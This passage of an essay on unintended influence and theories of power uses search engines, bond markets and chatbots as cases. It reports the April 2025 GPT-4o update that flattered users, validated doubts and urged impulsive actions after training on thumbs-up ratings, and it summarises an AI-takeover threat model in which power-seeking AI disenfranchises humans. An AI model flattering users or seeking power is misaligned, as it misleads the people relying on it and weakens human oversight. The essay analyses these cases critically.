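# Unintended influence by widely used systems and the idea of distributed control

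## What is meant by influence, power and intention

Unintended influence is the effect that a system has on what people believe, want or do when nobody aims at that effect. Search engines, recommendation feeds, chatbots and financial markets all influence people in this way, and the largest of them reach hundreds of millions. Theorists disagree about whether this influence amounts to power. *Nobody to shoot* (Lukes and Hayward, 2012), a joint essay by two political theorists, sets out the two main positions. Steven Lukes ties power to responsibility, so that the powerful are always people or organisations who can answer for the limits they place on others. Clarissa Hayward thinks that limits for which nobody is responsible still belong in the study of power, provided that they come from society and that society could change them. If Hayward is right, a system that nobody controls may have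 considerable power over a population, and concerns about concentrated power may apply to it too.

Three cases illustrate unintended influence. In the first, a search engine changes its ranking formula to push down spam. A clinic drops from third to ninth in the results for a common medical question, and fewer people read its advice, although no engineer at the search company has heard of the clinic. In the second, a company retrains a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people consult, and the new version agrees with them more readily. Some of them go ahead with plans that the old version would have questioned. In the third, a government announces a budget, and thousands of investors sell its bonds to protect their own portfolios. The price falls, and the interest rate on new government borrowing rises until the government withdraws the budget. This can happen even if none of the investors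 had a view on the policy or was large enough to change it alone.

### Three readings of "unintended"

People who call an effect unintended may mean different things. They may mean that the system has no aims, as a bond market has none. They may mean that the operator did not aim at the effect, whether or not the system did. Or they may mean only that the operator did not want the effect for its own sake, even though they foresaw it and went ahead, as when a factory owner runs the factory knowing where the smoke will settle.

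A system's influence can differ widely from what its developer intended, as one well-documented episode shows. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions "in ways that were not intended". The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

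In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

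It is unclear whether the system had an aim. OpenAI wrote that the update "aimed to please the user". A critic quoted in Fortune (2025) went further and said that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it", which implies that the system had an intention the company did not share. A more cautious description is that training had made agreeable answers more probable, and that talk of goals is shorthand for this. The episode does not show which description is right, and the difference matters little to the person getting bad advice.

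The company's aims are easier to establish, up to a point. Its Model Spec, a published statement of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the affair, explained that desirable qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects". But OpenAI did aim for answers that users like, and it got them through flattery, which it had ruled out.

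Accounts conflict on how far OpenAI foresaw the problem. OpenAI says that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, that no test before release measured it, and that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off" without explicitly flagging sycophancy. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The technology news site The Decoder, summarising an investigation by the *New York Times*, gives a harsher account, in which the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic and management approved it to put engagement first. Both sources are imperfect, since one is a company's account of its own mistake and the other is a second-hand summary of newspaper reporting, and they differ on the most important fact, what the testers told management. The general risk was already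 known, however. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a 2023 study from Anthropic, a rival developer, which found that the models that score answers in training often give higher scores to sycophantic ones.

The same flattery was therefore unintended by OpenAI according to the company, intended by the system according to the critic, and foreseen and accepted according to the account in The Decoder. The bond market is different because it has no operator whose intentions anyone could examine. Calling an influence "unintended" is therefore not very informative unless one specifies who did not intend it.

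In Cardiff University's *The Dark Side of Digital Influence* (2024), the philosopher Michael Klenk argues that AI, by generating and selecting the messages people see, can also lead well-meaning influencers to manipulate people without noticing. He adds that the harms of technology mostly come from neglect and ignorance of what a design implies, and rarely from ill intention. Klenk presents this as the lesson of decades of philosophy of technology and gives no figures. The OpenAI episode fits this pattern if OpenAI's account of it is true.

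### Influence, effective power, control and steerability

Influence is any causal effect of a system on what people believe, want or do. It need not be intended or harmful. A search engine that helps someone find a better doctor has influenced that person.

Effective power is the capacity to change what a population does, judged by outcomes, whether or not anyone holds or intends it. Unlike influence, it can exist without being used. A search company that leaves its ranking formula unchanged for a year keeps its effective power, since a change on the last day would redirect as many readers as a change on the first.

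This broad notion considers only outcomes, so it counts a hard winter as having effective power over what people wear. Many theorists would not call that power at all. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, counts an outcome as the result of an agent's power only if the agent favours it in some sense. The broad notion is useful because it lets an observer measure how much effect a system has before deciding who, if anyone, is responsible.

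Control is narrower than influence because it requires feedback, in which something detects departures from a particular state and corrects them. Rain influences how many people carry umbrellas but doesn't control it, since the rain doesn't change in response to the number of umbrellas.

Steerability is the degree to which an identifiable agent could redirect a system's influence if it chose to. This is close to power as such, which Gilabert's *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* defines as the extent to which agents can voluntarily determine whether an outcome occurs. However, effective power can exist even when steerability is nearly zero.

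OpenAI has a great deal of control over how ChatGPT behaves. Late on Sunday 27 April 2025, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any conversation, to make the model less flattering. The next day it started to restore the older model, which took about 24 hours. According to Fortune, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed that the faulty prompt had included an instruction to match the user's "vibe" and tone. If that is right, a few lines of English shaped part of what a vast number of people were hearing from ChatGPT. But this control is of little use when OpenAI hasn't noticed a problem, and it took a weekend of live use for the company to notice this one.

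Nobody has comparable control over a bond market, because nobody can return it to the state it was in last week. A central bank can buy bonds to push the price up, and sometimes this is enough, but traders are free to respond as they please.

An unintended influence is also less reassuring in a highly steerable system, because keeping it after the developer learns of it is a deliberate choice. Once OpenAI knew what the update was doing, for example, leaving it in place would have been a decision.

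### Power-over and power-to

Political theorists use "power" in two main senses, power over other people and power to bring about outcomes. *The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh, 2023) describes these as rivals. On one view, all social power reduces to power over other people. On the other, power over people is a special case of the more basic power to bring about outcomes. Abizadeh defends the second view.

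Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not do. The definition goes back to the political scientist Robert Dahl, and the philosopher Adam Bales adopts it in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). Bales stresses that power-over need not be bad for those under it. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit, and it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. Bales reserves "domination" for illegitimate power-over. He also notes that because power-over is an ability, a person can have it without exercising it.

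Power-to is the capacity to act. Bales uses a broad version, the capacity to take a wide range of actions. He thinks the most important part is the capacity to build a flourishing life by getting food and shelter, forming friendships and doing things that seem worth doing.

The power-to that one party loses often becomes another party's power-over. If a search company demoted the clinic to favour a business partner, the clinic would lose readers and the company would have used its power over what those readers see. But in the bond market case, the government has lost the power to carry out its budget without any investor gaining the power to make governments change their budgets. An investor who tried to force such a change alone the following month would have no effect.

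The chatbot falls somewhere in between. A person who relies on flattering advice may become less able to judge a plan, which is a loss of power-to. OpenAI did not thereby get that person to do anything in particular, though it was always able to change the advice that everyone received, which looks much more like power-over than anything an investor has. Someone who looks only for power-over will therefore notice OpenAI and miss the market, while looking only at lost power-to brings in both losses but may obscure the fact that people can complain to OpenAI about one of them.

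### Why scale matters

Small effects on individuals can be large effects on a population. Suppose that a system raises the probability that a person picks one of two options from 50% to 51%. Neither that person nor anyone watching could tell. Now suppose that 100 million people face the same choice:

100,000,000 × 0.01 = 1,000,000

About one million choices have moved. If the two options would otherwise have tied, the favoured one now leads by two million, because each choice that moves takes one from the other option and adds one to the favoured option.

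Chance alone would almost never produce a shift of a million. If 100 million people choose independently, each with even odds, the total for one option typically differs from 50 million by about 5,000, because individual differences mostly cancel out. A shift 200 times that size can occur when the same influence pushes many people in the same direction.

Operators can overlook such effects because detecting them takes a large sample. An experimenter would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a move from 50% to 51%, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The experimenter would also have to measure the right choice. OpenAI tested the April 2025 update on a small number of users before release, using measures such as their ratings and usage patterns. It later said that these tests lacked the signals to show the sycophancy in enough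 detail.

In its first statement on the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and acknowledged that a single default personality could not suit them all. By December 2026 the figure was more than 1.2 billion a week, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). An effect of one percentage point across all of those users would amount to 12 million people. That is a rough upper limit for any single choice, since chatbot users do not all ask about the same thing, and a model may nudge different people in opposite directions.

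The chatbot and search cases are also merging. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI manager said that ChatGPT handled about one search-like query for every five on Google, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. The company did not explain how it made the comparison, and it apparently counts every question that triggers a web search, where others might count conversations. The analytics firm Ahrefs estimated about 12%, using data from mid-2025. On either figure, people now ask a chatbot many questions they used to ask a search engine, and instead of a list of links they get an answer that its developer's training has already shaped.

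### Why the question matters for the long-term future

Much of the concern about the long-term effects of AI is about the seizure of power. As Bales describes the usual argument, future AI systems may pursue goals, and because power is useful for nearly any goal, many of them may try to acquire money, technology and influence until humans no longer decide where civilisation goes. He calls this last stage disenfranchisement, and says the case for expecting AI systems to become so powerful remains speculative. Another worry is that a small group of people might use AI to seize power themselves.

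Bales also mentions a possibility in which nobody seizes power. People might use AI systems in more and more settings until the world became too complex for humans to understand or meaningfully shape. He thinks this possibility deserves reflection but sets it aside because his subject is takeover. It is the bond market case on a far larger scale, because humanity would lose power-to without anyone necessarily gaining the matching power-over.

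If that can happen, then watching for people or machines that seek power will miss some of what matters. Someone watching for power-seeking would look for hidden plans, hoarded resources and attempts to escape oversight, and would find none of these among investors who are each managing a portfolio, or in a training process that has learned from the thumbs-up button.

It is hard to say in advance whether a loss of control would be easier to reverse if no one had gained power from it. No one would be defending a position of power, and OpenAI undid its update in about a day once it had decided to. But no one in a market has a tyrant's power to order a stop.

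Lukes's position is a serious objection to stretching the word "power" this far. If power can exist without a holder, a company that could switch off its product may claim that nobody is responsible for the product's influence. This risk is a reason to ask first how steerable a system is and who can steer it, but it does not show that someone controls every system.

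## Philosophical arguments over whether power needs an intention

When the search company pushed down spam, the clinic fell to ninth place, but nobody at the company meant to change what the clinic's readers learned about their health. Whether the company exercised power over those readers depends on whether power requires intention, which philosophers and political scientists have disputed since at least the 1930s. The dispute also matters for recommendation feeds, the software that chooses which post or video each user sees next, because much of a feed's effect on people may be a by-product of holding their attention.

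### Intended effects and changed probabilities

In *The Forms of Power*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1938) defined power as "the production of intended effects". Someone who achieves many intended effects therefore has more power than someone who achieves few, although Russell allowed that such comparisons soon become impossible. If two artists both want to paint well and get rich, and one only paints well while the other only gets rich, nobody can tell which has more power. The sociologist Dennis Wrong, whom Abizadeh lists among the later defenders of this view, treated power as a capacity but also tied it to intended effects.

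On this definition, the search company exercised power over the spammers but not over the clinic's readers. The definition has some appeal, because a lorry driver who breaks down on a motorway delays thousands of people, and nobody would call him powerful. But it also implies that a company exercises no power through harm it knows its product causes, as long as it does not intend that harm.

Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, an article of 1957, left intention out and looked at probabilities. A man who stands on a street corner and silently commands drivers to keep right has no power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who sends cars left or right at a junction where most would have gone straight does have power. Dahl measured the amount as the difference between two probabilities:

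M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B does something if A performs a certain act, and p₂ is the probability without that act. Dahl imagines a student, Jones, who has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99%. Dahl's power over Jones's holiday reading is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

M can be negative. In Dahl's example, a father has "negative power" over his son if the son goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow the lawn, and would otherwise have stayed at home. Dahl points out that the measure does not depend on what A intends, so the search company's new formula can count as power. If a person with the relevant question had a 12% chance of reading the clinic's advice before the change and a 2% chance afterwards, M is −0.10.

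Dahl restricts the holders of power to people and groups of people, so in this example the power belongs to the company and not to its formula. He also found no valid way to add up power over different people and different acts. He could get ten students to take a Friday exam they would rather have missed, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought no one could say who had more power without treating the two relationships as comparable. The same difficulty arises in comparing a feed that slightly changes what a billion people watch with a boss who can dismiss ten employees.

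### Getting what one wants without trying

Some people consistently get what they want without doing anything about it. Brian Barry and Keith Dowding, political theorists who model people as strategic pursuers of their own preferences, call this luck rather than power. Lukes and Haglund (2005) quote and dispute their definitions in *Power and Luck*.

Barry defines luck as the probability that you get what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the amount by which trying raises that probability. If a trade association gets the laws it wants 70% of the time when it does nothing and 75% when it lobbies, its luck is 0.70 and its decisiveness is only 0.05. For Barry, an actor's power grows with how much opposition it can overcome. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will get more outcomes that suit it, but that makes it luckier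 than Costa Rica, not more powerful.

Dowding wants a measure of power that stays the same when other people change their minds. He therefore defines power as the probability of getting what you want if you act, taken across all possible worlds that differ from the actual one only in what everyone else prefers. He uses the term "systematic luck" for luck that comes with a social position, and his main example is capitalists. Politicians with an election approaching avoid policies that would damage business, so business owners benefit without having to intervene. Dowding would test whether the owners also have power by looking at what happens when someone challenges their interests. They have power if they can respond, and otherwise they were only lucky. He also warns against a "blame fallacy", the inference that because some people are powerless, other people must be keeping them so.

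A social media company could use this vocabulary to defend itself. If its feed makes people lonelier and lonely people watch more, the company gains from an effect it never sought, and it could say that it was lucky and did not exercise power.

Barry disagreed with Dowding about whether capitalists have power over governments. Barry (2002), in *Capitalists rule ok?*, argued that the reasons for denying that owners of capital have this power would equally show that voters have no power over governments and consumers none over producers. Replying to Dowding's criticism, Barry (2003), in *Capitalists Rule. OK?*, added that only "ad hoc and arbitrary limitations" on the concept of power could support the denial. This is awkward for Dowding, who according to Barry accepts that voters collectively have power over governments. Governments plainly adjust to what voters want, even though a single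 voter almost never decides an election and few voters set out to frighten a minister. Dowding's later response to commentators, *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*, still explains powerlessness by collective action problems, the difficulties groups have in acting together. It also discusses what these problems and systematic luck imply for individual responsibility.

Lukes and Haglund object that systematic luck explains nothing. A single lottery win is luck, they argue, but when outcomes match a group's interests for decades, something must be producing the match, and calling it luck avoids looking for the cause. They cite Scandinavia, where countries with a social democratic history distribute income and welfare differently, as evidence that political choices determine how much power capitalists have. They make a similar argument about people who fail to organise. American workers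 find it hard to form unions because the law protects them weakly against dismissal and because companies can outlast them in a dispute. If so, identifiable people are causing the workers' supposed bad luck.

The dispute is partly about wording, since Dowding himself says that systematic luck is not random and explains it by the way society is structured. But the two sides also disagree about where an investigation should stop. Dowding would stop after finding that a group could not organise, while Lukes and Haglund want to know who made organising difficult. Gilabert would side with them on method, because he thinks a narrow definition rules out some explanations of how power works before anyone has examined them. However, Lukes and Haglund's examples illustrate their view without testing it, and they concede that an investigator has to show that power is at work rather than assume it.

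### Shaping what people want

Barry and Dowding take people's preferences as given. Lukes thinks this leaves out the most effective kind of power, in which an agent affects what others believe and want so that they never want to object. He adds this to two other kinds of power, winning an open conflict and keeping a grievance off the agenda so that no open conflict occurs. In a later exchange with Dowding about why people under domination seem to accept it willingly, Lukes argues that power can work through inaction and "in unconsidered ways", and that even its holders may be unaware of it.

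Steven Lukes and LaDawn Haglund give several reasons to drop the requirement of an intention. Officials follow procedures with consequences they do not foresee, and investors make decisions that put strangers out of work. It would be odd to say that these effects are beyond the officials' and investors' power merely because they do not know about them. Doing nothing can also be an exercise of power, as when the US government under George W. Bush declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Lukes and Haglund count an omission only if the agent could have intervened and can reasonably be held responsible for not doing so. Lukes can therefore accept unintended power while insisting, as he does in his essay with Hayward, that somebody must hold it.

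It is hard to find evidence of power that shapes people's preferences, because contented people may have formed the same preferences without it, and the two cases look the same from outside. A theory on which power works best when nobody can observe it is also hard to refute. The influence of recommendation feeds is easier to test than class domination, because a company can change the feed for a random half of its users and see whether their preferences diverge from those of the other half.

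### Three tests for an agent's power

Abizadeh agrees with Lukes that an agent can have power without intending anything, but he argues that power is, at its core, the capacity to obtain what the agent might want. In one example, a man takes out his wallet to give money to a beggar, and a thief sees the wallet and robs him. Displaying the wallet greatly raises the probability of the robbery, so Dahl's measure would wrongly give the victim considerable power over the thief. On Abizadeh's account, the victim exercises no power because he does not favour being robbed, but an undercover police officer who displayed a wallet in the same way to catch a known mugger would be exercising power.

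This is the welcome test, which has two forms. The after form (*ex post*) applies to something that has already happened, and is met if the agent favoured the outcome. The before form (*ex ante*) applies to power that the agent may never use, and is met if the outcome would come about were the agent to favour it. John Stuart Mill deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife, but he still had it, because he would have got his way if he had wanted to.

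Agential power, which works through what an agent deliberately does, has to meet two further conditions. Under the intentional action test, the outcome must come about through the agent's intentional actions, though these need not be decisive. For example, three assassins push a car over a cliff with a victim in the boot, but any two of them could have done it. The victim would still have died if one had stayed at home, so Dahl's M is zero for each assassin, which would mean that none of them had any power to commit the murder. Abizadeh looks for a set of conditions that is just enough to produce the outcome. The first and second assassins together are such a set, and it would not be enough without the first, so his push is a partial cause. By the same reasoning, each investor who sells government bonds is a minute partial cause of the fall in their price.

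Under the linkage test, the agent's favourable attitude towards the outcome must help explain the intention behind the action. Intending the outcome is sufficient but not necessary. In one of Abizadeh's cases, a film mogul uses his hold over women's careers to coerce them into sex. Women in the industry come to fear him, and a culture of deference grows up on his sets. He did not act to create that culture, but he likes it as part of a general preference for subordinating women, and that preference explains what he did. He therefore exercised power in bringing the culture about. He also caused his own imprisonment, but that was not an exercise of power, because he did not favour it.

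The Devout Tyrant is a harder case because he neither intends nor favours any particular effect on his subjects. His only aim is to carry out his religious adviser's directives, and he is indifferent to his subjects, although their welfare depends entirely on what he does. Abizadeh still holds that he exercises immense power in producing these effects, because he favours his actions and their consequences taken as a whole, and he favours his own effectiveness, which helps to explain why he acts. Agents can also exercise power in producing effects they regret, if the regret is too weak to change their minds. Abizadeh mentions members of the upper classes who can foresee that their actions help to keep others in misery but carry on, and industrial "disrupters" who only want to stir things up and see what happens.

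This makes the test easy to meet. The effectiveness condition limits it, since otherwise an indifferent person would exercise power over every remote consequence of their actions. Unfortunately, that condition would also be the hardest for an outsider to check.

### Power without action

The Mafia Godfather's henchmen know his aims so well that he does not need to give orders. When a police officer starts to build a case against him, they kill the officer without telling the Godfather about the threat. Nothing he intentionally did brought about the killing, so it fails the intentional action test. But he would have wanted it, and had he wanted something else, the henchmen would have tried to do that instead. This is elicitory power, for which passing both forms of the welcome test is enough.

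A critic might reply that the godfather is acting indirectly, because the henchmen obey out of fear of what he did to disloyal men in the past or would do to them in future. Abizadeh answers that past actions may have built the godfather's reputation, but that he is not acting now. He also describes two godfathers who pose no threat. One is a figurehead who cannot punish anybody, and his henchmen serve him because they would fall with him if a rival gang brought him down. The other is old and bedridden, and his henchmen serve him because they can no longer imagine doing anything else. Outcomes still follow both men's preferences, and the critic cannot explain this by pointing to revenge they would take.

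Abizadeh returns to Dowding's example of the Capitalist Giant. The owner of a giant corporation wants to maximise profits and will move the company elsewhere if the government raises corporate tax. The government knows how such corporations behave, so it keeps the tax low. The owner has made no threat, does not intend to harm the country, and need not have done anything in the past to worry the government. Abizadeh counts the low tax as a result of the owner's power, though the case assumes that governments respond to the risk of capital flight in this way.

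Dowding would call the owner lucky. Abizadeh replies that with power, unlike luck, the outcome would change if the agent's preferences did. If a neighbour happens to splash water on your dry garden, you have merely benefited, unless her actions depend on what you want. This holds even when the benefit is regular. Someone who gets clean water from the tap every day has no power over the supply in this sense, since the tap would still deliver water if they came to prefer kombucha. By this test the Capitalist Giant does have power, because the government sets the tax to suit him.

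This is a good answer for the godfather and the giant, whose own preferences drive what others do. It is less convincing for the most extreme case in the paper, a small business owner whose family duties prevent him from moving. The government keeps taxes low because hundreds of other owners could move. Abizadeh says that the immobile owner has power too, because the outcome varies with his preferences. If profits came to depend on educated workers, all the owners would want higher taxes to pay for schooling, and the government would raise them. But in that example all the owners' preferences change together. If only the immobile owner changed his mind, taxes would stay the same. He closely resembles Mexico in Barry's example, which does well because a powerful neighbour wants the same things. Abizadeh partly concedes the point when he discusses responsibility. He suspects that someone whose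 power comes only from sharing other people's preferences is not a proper target for resentment, though others may still ask that person to help prevent the harm.

### A recommendation feed under the tests

Abizadeh's cases are about people, and applying his tests to software is this report's inference. Suppose a company trains a video feed to keep people watching for as long as possible. The trained feed offers its most gripping videos late at night, when users would otherwise have gone to bed, and millions of them sleep less, though nobody at the company planned this.

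If the feed has no attitudes, it fails the after form of the welcome test because it did not favour the loss of sleep. It also fails the before form because it could not come to favour earlier bedtimes. An engineer could retrain it to recommend duller videos at night, but the outcome would then follow the engineer's preferences. The feed lacks an agent's power, but it has causal power, as a storm or a drug does, and its effective power may be very large if judged by outcomes alone.

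Whether the company exercises power over the lost sleep depends on what it knows and how it would respond. If it does not know about the lost sleep and would change the feed at once if it found out, then the lost sleep is not part of any package it favours, and the company has caused the loss without exercising power over it. If instead it resembles the disrupters, content with whatever follows so long as its product has an effect, it exercises power even over consequences that nobody has noticed. Outsiders can tell these companies apart only once the consequences become known. OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic update within days, which is some evidence that it had not accepted the flattery as part of the package, although a company may also withdraw a product to protect its reputation.

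If the company's researchers measure the lost sleep and its managers decide that the extra viewing is worth it, the lost sleep becomes a foreseen by-product that they accept, even if they sincerely regret it. To count as exercising power over this effect, the company must also favour its own effectiveness and act partly for that reason. A company that sells advertisers its ability to hold people's attention would find it hard to deny doing so.

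The company has much wider power in advance, because under the before form of the welcome test it need not want an outcome or even have thought of it. If the company could get people to bed earlier by changing the feed, it already has the power to do so. The same is true of any other outcome it could bring about if it came to favour that outcome. This power is limited by the company's competence, so a company that wanted to end loneliness but had no idea what to recommend would not have the power to end it merely because its feed affects how lonely people are.

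The company may also have elicitory power. Video makers who depend on the feed might guess what the company would like and avoid subjects that could embarrass it without being told to, much as the henchmen do.

More surprisingly, users also pass the welcome test. Someone who develops a taste for gardening soon gets gardening videos without asking for them, and would have got chess videos if they had preferred chess. On Abizadeh's definition, a personalised feed therefore gives each user a little elicitory power over what appears on their own screen. Lukes would object that the feed may have helped to produce the taste it satisfies. The welcome test takes a person's preferences as they are, so it cannot distinguish a feed that responds to users' tastes from one that first shaped those tastes.

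If the company has power over the lost sleep, it may also be answerable for it. Many philosophers hold that people are responsible only for their choices and what follows from them. On that view, a company that never looked into its users' sleep would not be responsible for the loss. Abizadeh disagrees, because people regularly resent others for involuntary indifference or contempt, and he thinks they are right to when the attitude reflects the other person's judgement about what matters. Ignorance can still be an excuse. He also suggests that an agent whose preferences produced an outcome without any choice may owe an explanation or compensation, but should perhaps not face coercive penalties from the state. On this theory, Lukes's worry about power for which nobody answers is therefore less pressing than it first appears, at least where a system has an operator.

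### Whether an AI system can itself be an actor

A test that relies on wants has trouble with official decisions. Lukes and Haglund give the example of a judge, who exercises power in sentencing a defendant even though her personal wants are supposed to be irrelevant. Abizadeh can reply that the judge favours following the correct procedure and having her ruling take effect, as he says of a civil servant who cares only about procedure. But software favours nothing, even when it rejects benefit claims under the same rules as an official. The test therefore implies that a claimant is subject to the official's power but not to the software's, even if the rejection letter is the same.

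In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) would avoid this result by treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of societal actor, alongside people, the state and businesses. They say this claim is functional and does not imply that AI systems are conscious or should have legal personhood. They argue that societies came to treat corporations as actors because others had to negotiate with them, regulate them and hold them to account, not because anyone thought corporations had souls.

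On their criterion, an entity functions as an actor when others must adapt their behaviour to its operations, treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. A bank that freezes an account because a fraud detection system flagged it is responding to another actor, as are video makers who change their style to suit a recommendation algorithm. Markets, such as the bond market, do not qualify, because they emerge from the actions of many participants and produce no decision that anyone could trace to a single source.

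The proposal describes something real, since it makes little practical difference to a jobseeker rejected by screening software whether the software has attitudes. But the criterion is too broad. Drivers must organise their behaviour around a traffic light and treat its signals as commands, and they cannot override it, yet nobody thinks that traffic lights are a force in society alongside the state. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could exclude traffic lights by pointing to other qualities they list, such as the opacity of AI systems and the way such systems combine information from vast populations. Those qualities make a system hard to predict, but they do not show that the power belongs to the system rather than to the organisation that installed it.

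In their own examples, the organisation using the system could override it. Amazon scrapped its recruiting software after discovering that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". In 2020, a public outcry made the government abandon an algorithm that had lowered the exam grades of British pupils from disadvantaged schools, and use teachers' assessments instead. The applicants and pupils could not override these systems themselves, so whether a system meets the criterion depends on who is trying to override it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues conclude that an AI system gets all its legitimacy from the people and institutions behind it, and that it cannot explain itself or promise to reform. A corporation can do both, because it has directors who can learn that a policy does harm and decide whether to keep it. Through them it can also pass the welcome test, which weakens the comparison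 between corporations and software.

Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, treats power over others as a relation between agents in which one can affect another's interests, options, or beliefs and desires. Social structures often determine who has power over whom, but in his view only agents exercise it. He admits that he cannot settle whether structures have power, but he restricts the term to agents because other concepts already describe how structures distribute advantages, while no other concept describes the relation in which one agent is subject to another.

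On this account, software is merely a tool when its designers or operators effectively control it, in which case they hold the power. But Lazar does not rule out that a system could hold power itself. He suggests that A very probably has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under the effective control of another agent. A system that has learned its own behaviour and works at a speed and scale beyond its makers' control might meet these conditions. He names ChatGPT and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, as fairly clear cases.

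None of these conditions concerns what the system favours, so whether a system has power depends largely on what "could do otherwise" means. A feed would have recommended a different video if its inputs had been different, but a thermostat could do otherwise in that sense too. ChatGPT also fits the control condition poorly, since OpenAI was able to undo the sycophantic update once it decided to. One could answer that OpenAI's control was not effective until someone there noticed the problem, but then power would pass to the chatbot whenever the company stopped paying attention and return when it started again. It is simpler to say that OpenAI had the power throughout and failed to use it for a few days.

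The societal-actor proposal is therefore more useful as advice about which systems regulators should watch than as an account of who has power over the people affected.

### If a system had goals

Suppose a feed did favour the election of a particular candidate, chose its recommendations to bring that about, and succeeded. It would pass all three of Abizadeh's tests and would have exercised agential power over the voters. It could also have elicitory power. Video makers who talk about what the algorithm "likes" are now using a figure of speech, but if the feed had real preferences, people who tried to anticipate them would be in much the same position as the godfather's henchmen.

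The company would keep its own power as long as it could retrain the feed or switch it off. Abizadeh observes that you can get what you want by shaping the preferences of somebody who has elicitory power, and retraining the feed would do this literally. If the company could no longer do either, the feed's power would be largely independent of the company.

It is unclear what would count as favouring an outcome. In Abizadeh's theory, preferences are overall rankings that respond to reasons. Someone who prefers vanilla sorbet to chocolate on taste alone may change their mind after learning of a moral reason against the vanilla. A feed, by contrast, does not revise its training target in response to evidence about lost sleep. A chatbot that changes its recommendation when a user gives it a good argument is harder to classify, because it might be weighing reasons or only producing the kind of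 text that usually follows an argument. If the critic who said that GPT-4o had different goals from its makers meant it literally, he was describing an agent that could hold power over the people it flattered.

Such power would not automatically make a system responsible. Abizadeh requires a blameworthy agent to be able to recognise, assess and respond to reasons, so a system with preferences in his sense would already meet part of this requirement. Lazar requires less for power, since he thinks a system can exercise it without being conscious or a moral agent. If he is right, people could be subject to a system that it would make no sense to blame, and they would have to complain to whoever built it or kept it running.

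## How structural power and distributed control are defined

A bond market has no builder or operator to whom a government could complain. Theorists who think that such a market has power over a government usually call this power "structural". The word has several meanings, and a claim that is plausible under one may be false under another. Abizadeh distinguishes the power of a structure itself, the power to shape structures, and the power that an agent gets from its position.

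### The power of a structure

Abizadeh describes a social structure as relations between people that shared expectations, rules and habits keep fairly stable. He calls its causal power "structure power" and compares it to what the philosopher Fred Dretske called a structuring cause, a background condition that allows one event to cause another. For example, a doorbell's wiring allows pressing the button to ring the bell.

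Abizadeh sets structural power aside because he studies agents, who can favour one outcome over another. For Hayward it is central. In their dialogue, Lukes and Hayward argue about housing in older American cities, where the market favours white and wealthy residents over poor and racially oppressed ones. Part of this pattern is easy to trace to particular people, such as landlords who turn tenants away because of their race, officials who bend the law, and politicians who could fix the problem but do not recognise it as one. Lukes calls all of these people powerful, including the merely inept. Another part comes from renters, buyers, lenders and planners who each pursue their own interests. For example, a bank may lend little in a district because prices there are falling, while prices fall because buyers cannot get loans. Lukes calls this part a structural constraint and denies that it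 is power.

Hayward disagrees, because the constraint is significant, unequal and possible to remedy. An earlier article, *On power and responsibility* (Hayward, 2006), proposed a democratic standard for judging such constraints. Under this standard, power relations are more legitimate the more they let the people they affect help reshape them. A recommendation feed does badly by this standard, since its users cannot vote on how it ranks videos.

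Hayward's and Lukes's positions are closer than they look. As Hayward summarises him, Lukes calls a constraint structural only if the people who produce it could not direct the outcome even if they coordinated. So if a national government could reform the housing market, Lukes can say that the government has power and is failing to use it. They also agree that people can share political responsibility for an outcome without any of them being at fault. They still disagree about cases in which many people would have to change what they do and no existing body can organise them.

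*Structural responsibility*, a 2024 article in political theory, argues that people who occupy a position in a structure can disrupt it by refusing to behave as the position demands, and that they have a responsibility to do so. Its example is the "wages for housework" campaign, which it reads as a call to people to act from the position they occupied. This power is real but very small for each person. One woman who stops doing unpaid housework changes her own household but leaves the structure almost exactly as it was.

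Structures can also influence people without persuading them. The philosopher Rainer Forst explains power partly through the narratives people use to justify an arrangement to one another. Hayward replies in *On structural power* (2018) that some norms become incentives, which people later adopt as their own motives, and that others become practical know-how, which people learn with their bodies. Similarly, people who make videos for a feed could learn to put a surprise in the first few seconds because slower openings lose viewers, and after a year or two this could feel to them like good editing.

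Michel Foucault, the French philosopher and historian, described power as having no centre. In his books on prisons and sexuality, power spreads through ordinary practices such as examinations, timetables and medical records, which teach people what counts as normal and lead them to correct themselves. A fitness app that shows each user's daily steps next to the average would be a modern example, because it can lead people to walk more without anyone ordering them to. Lukes and Hayward credit Foucault's followers with important insights into how norms and identities limit what people can do, but object that these writers have not explained on what grounds anyone should criticise one power relation and accept another. This is a serious gap when judging a feed or a market, because if power is in every practice, finding it in a particular system shows very little.

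### The power to shape structures

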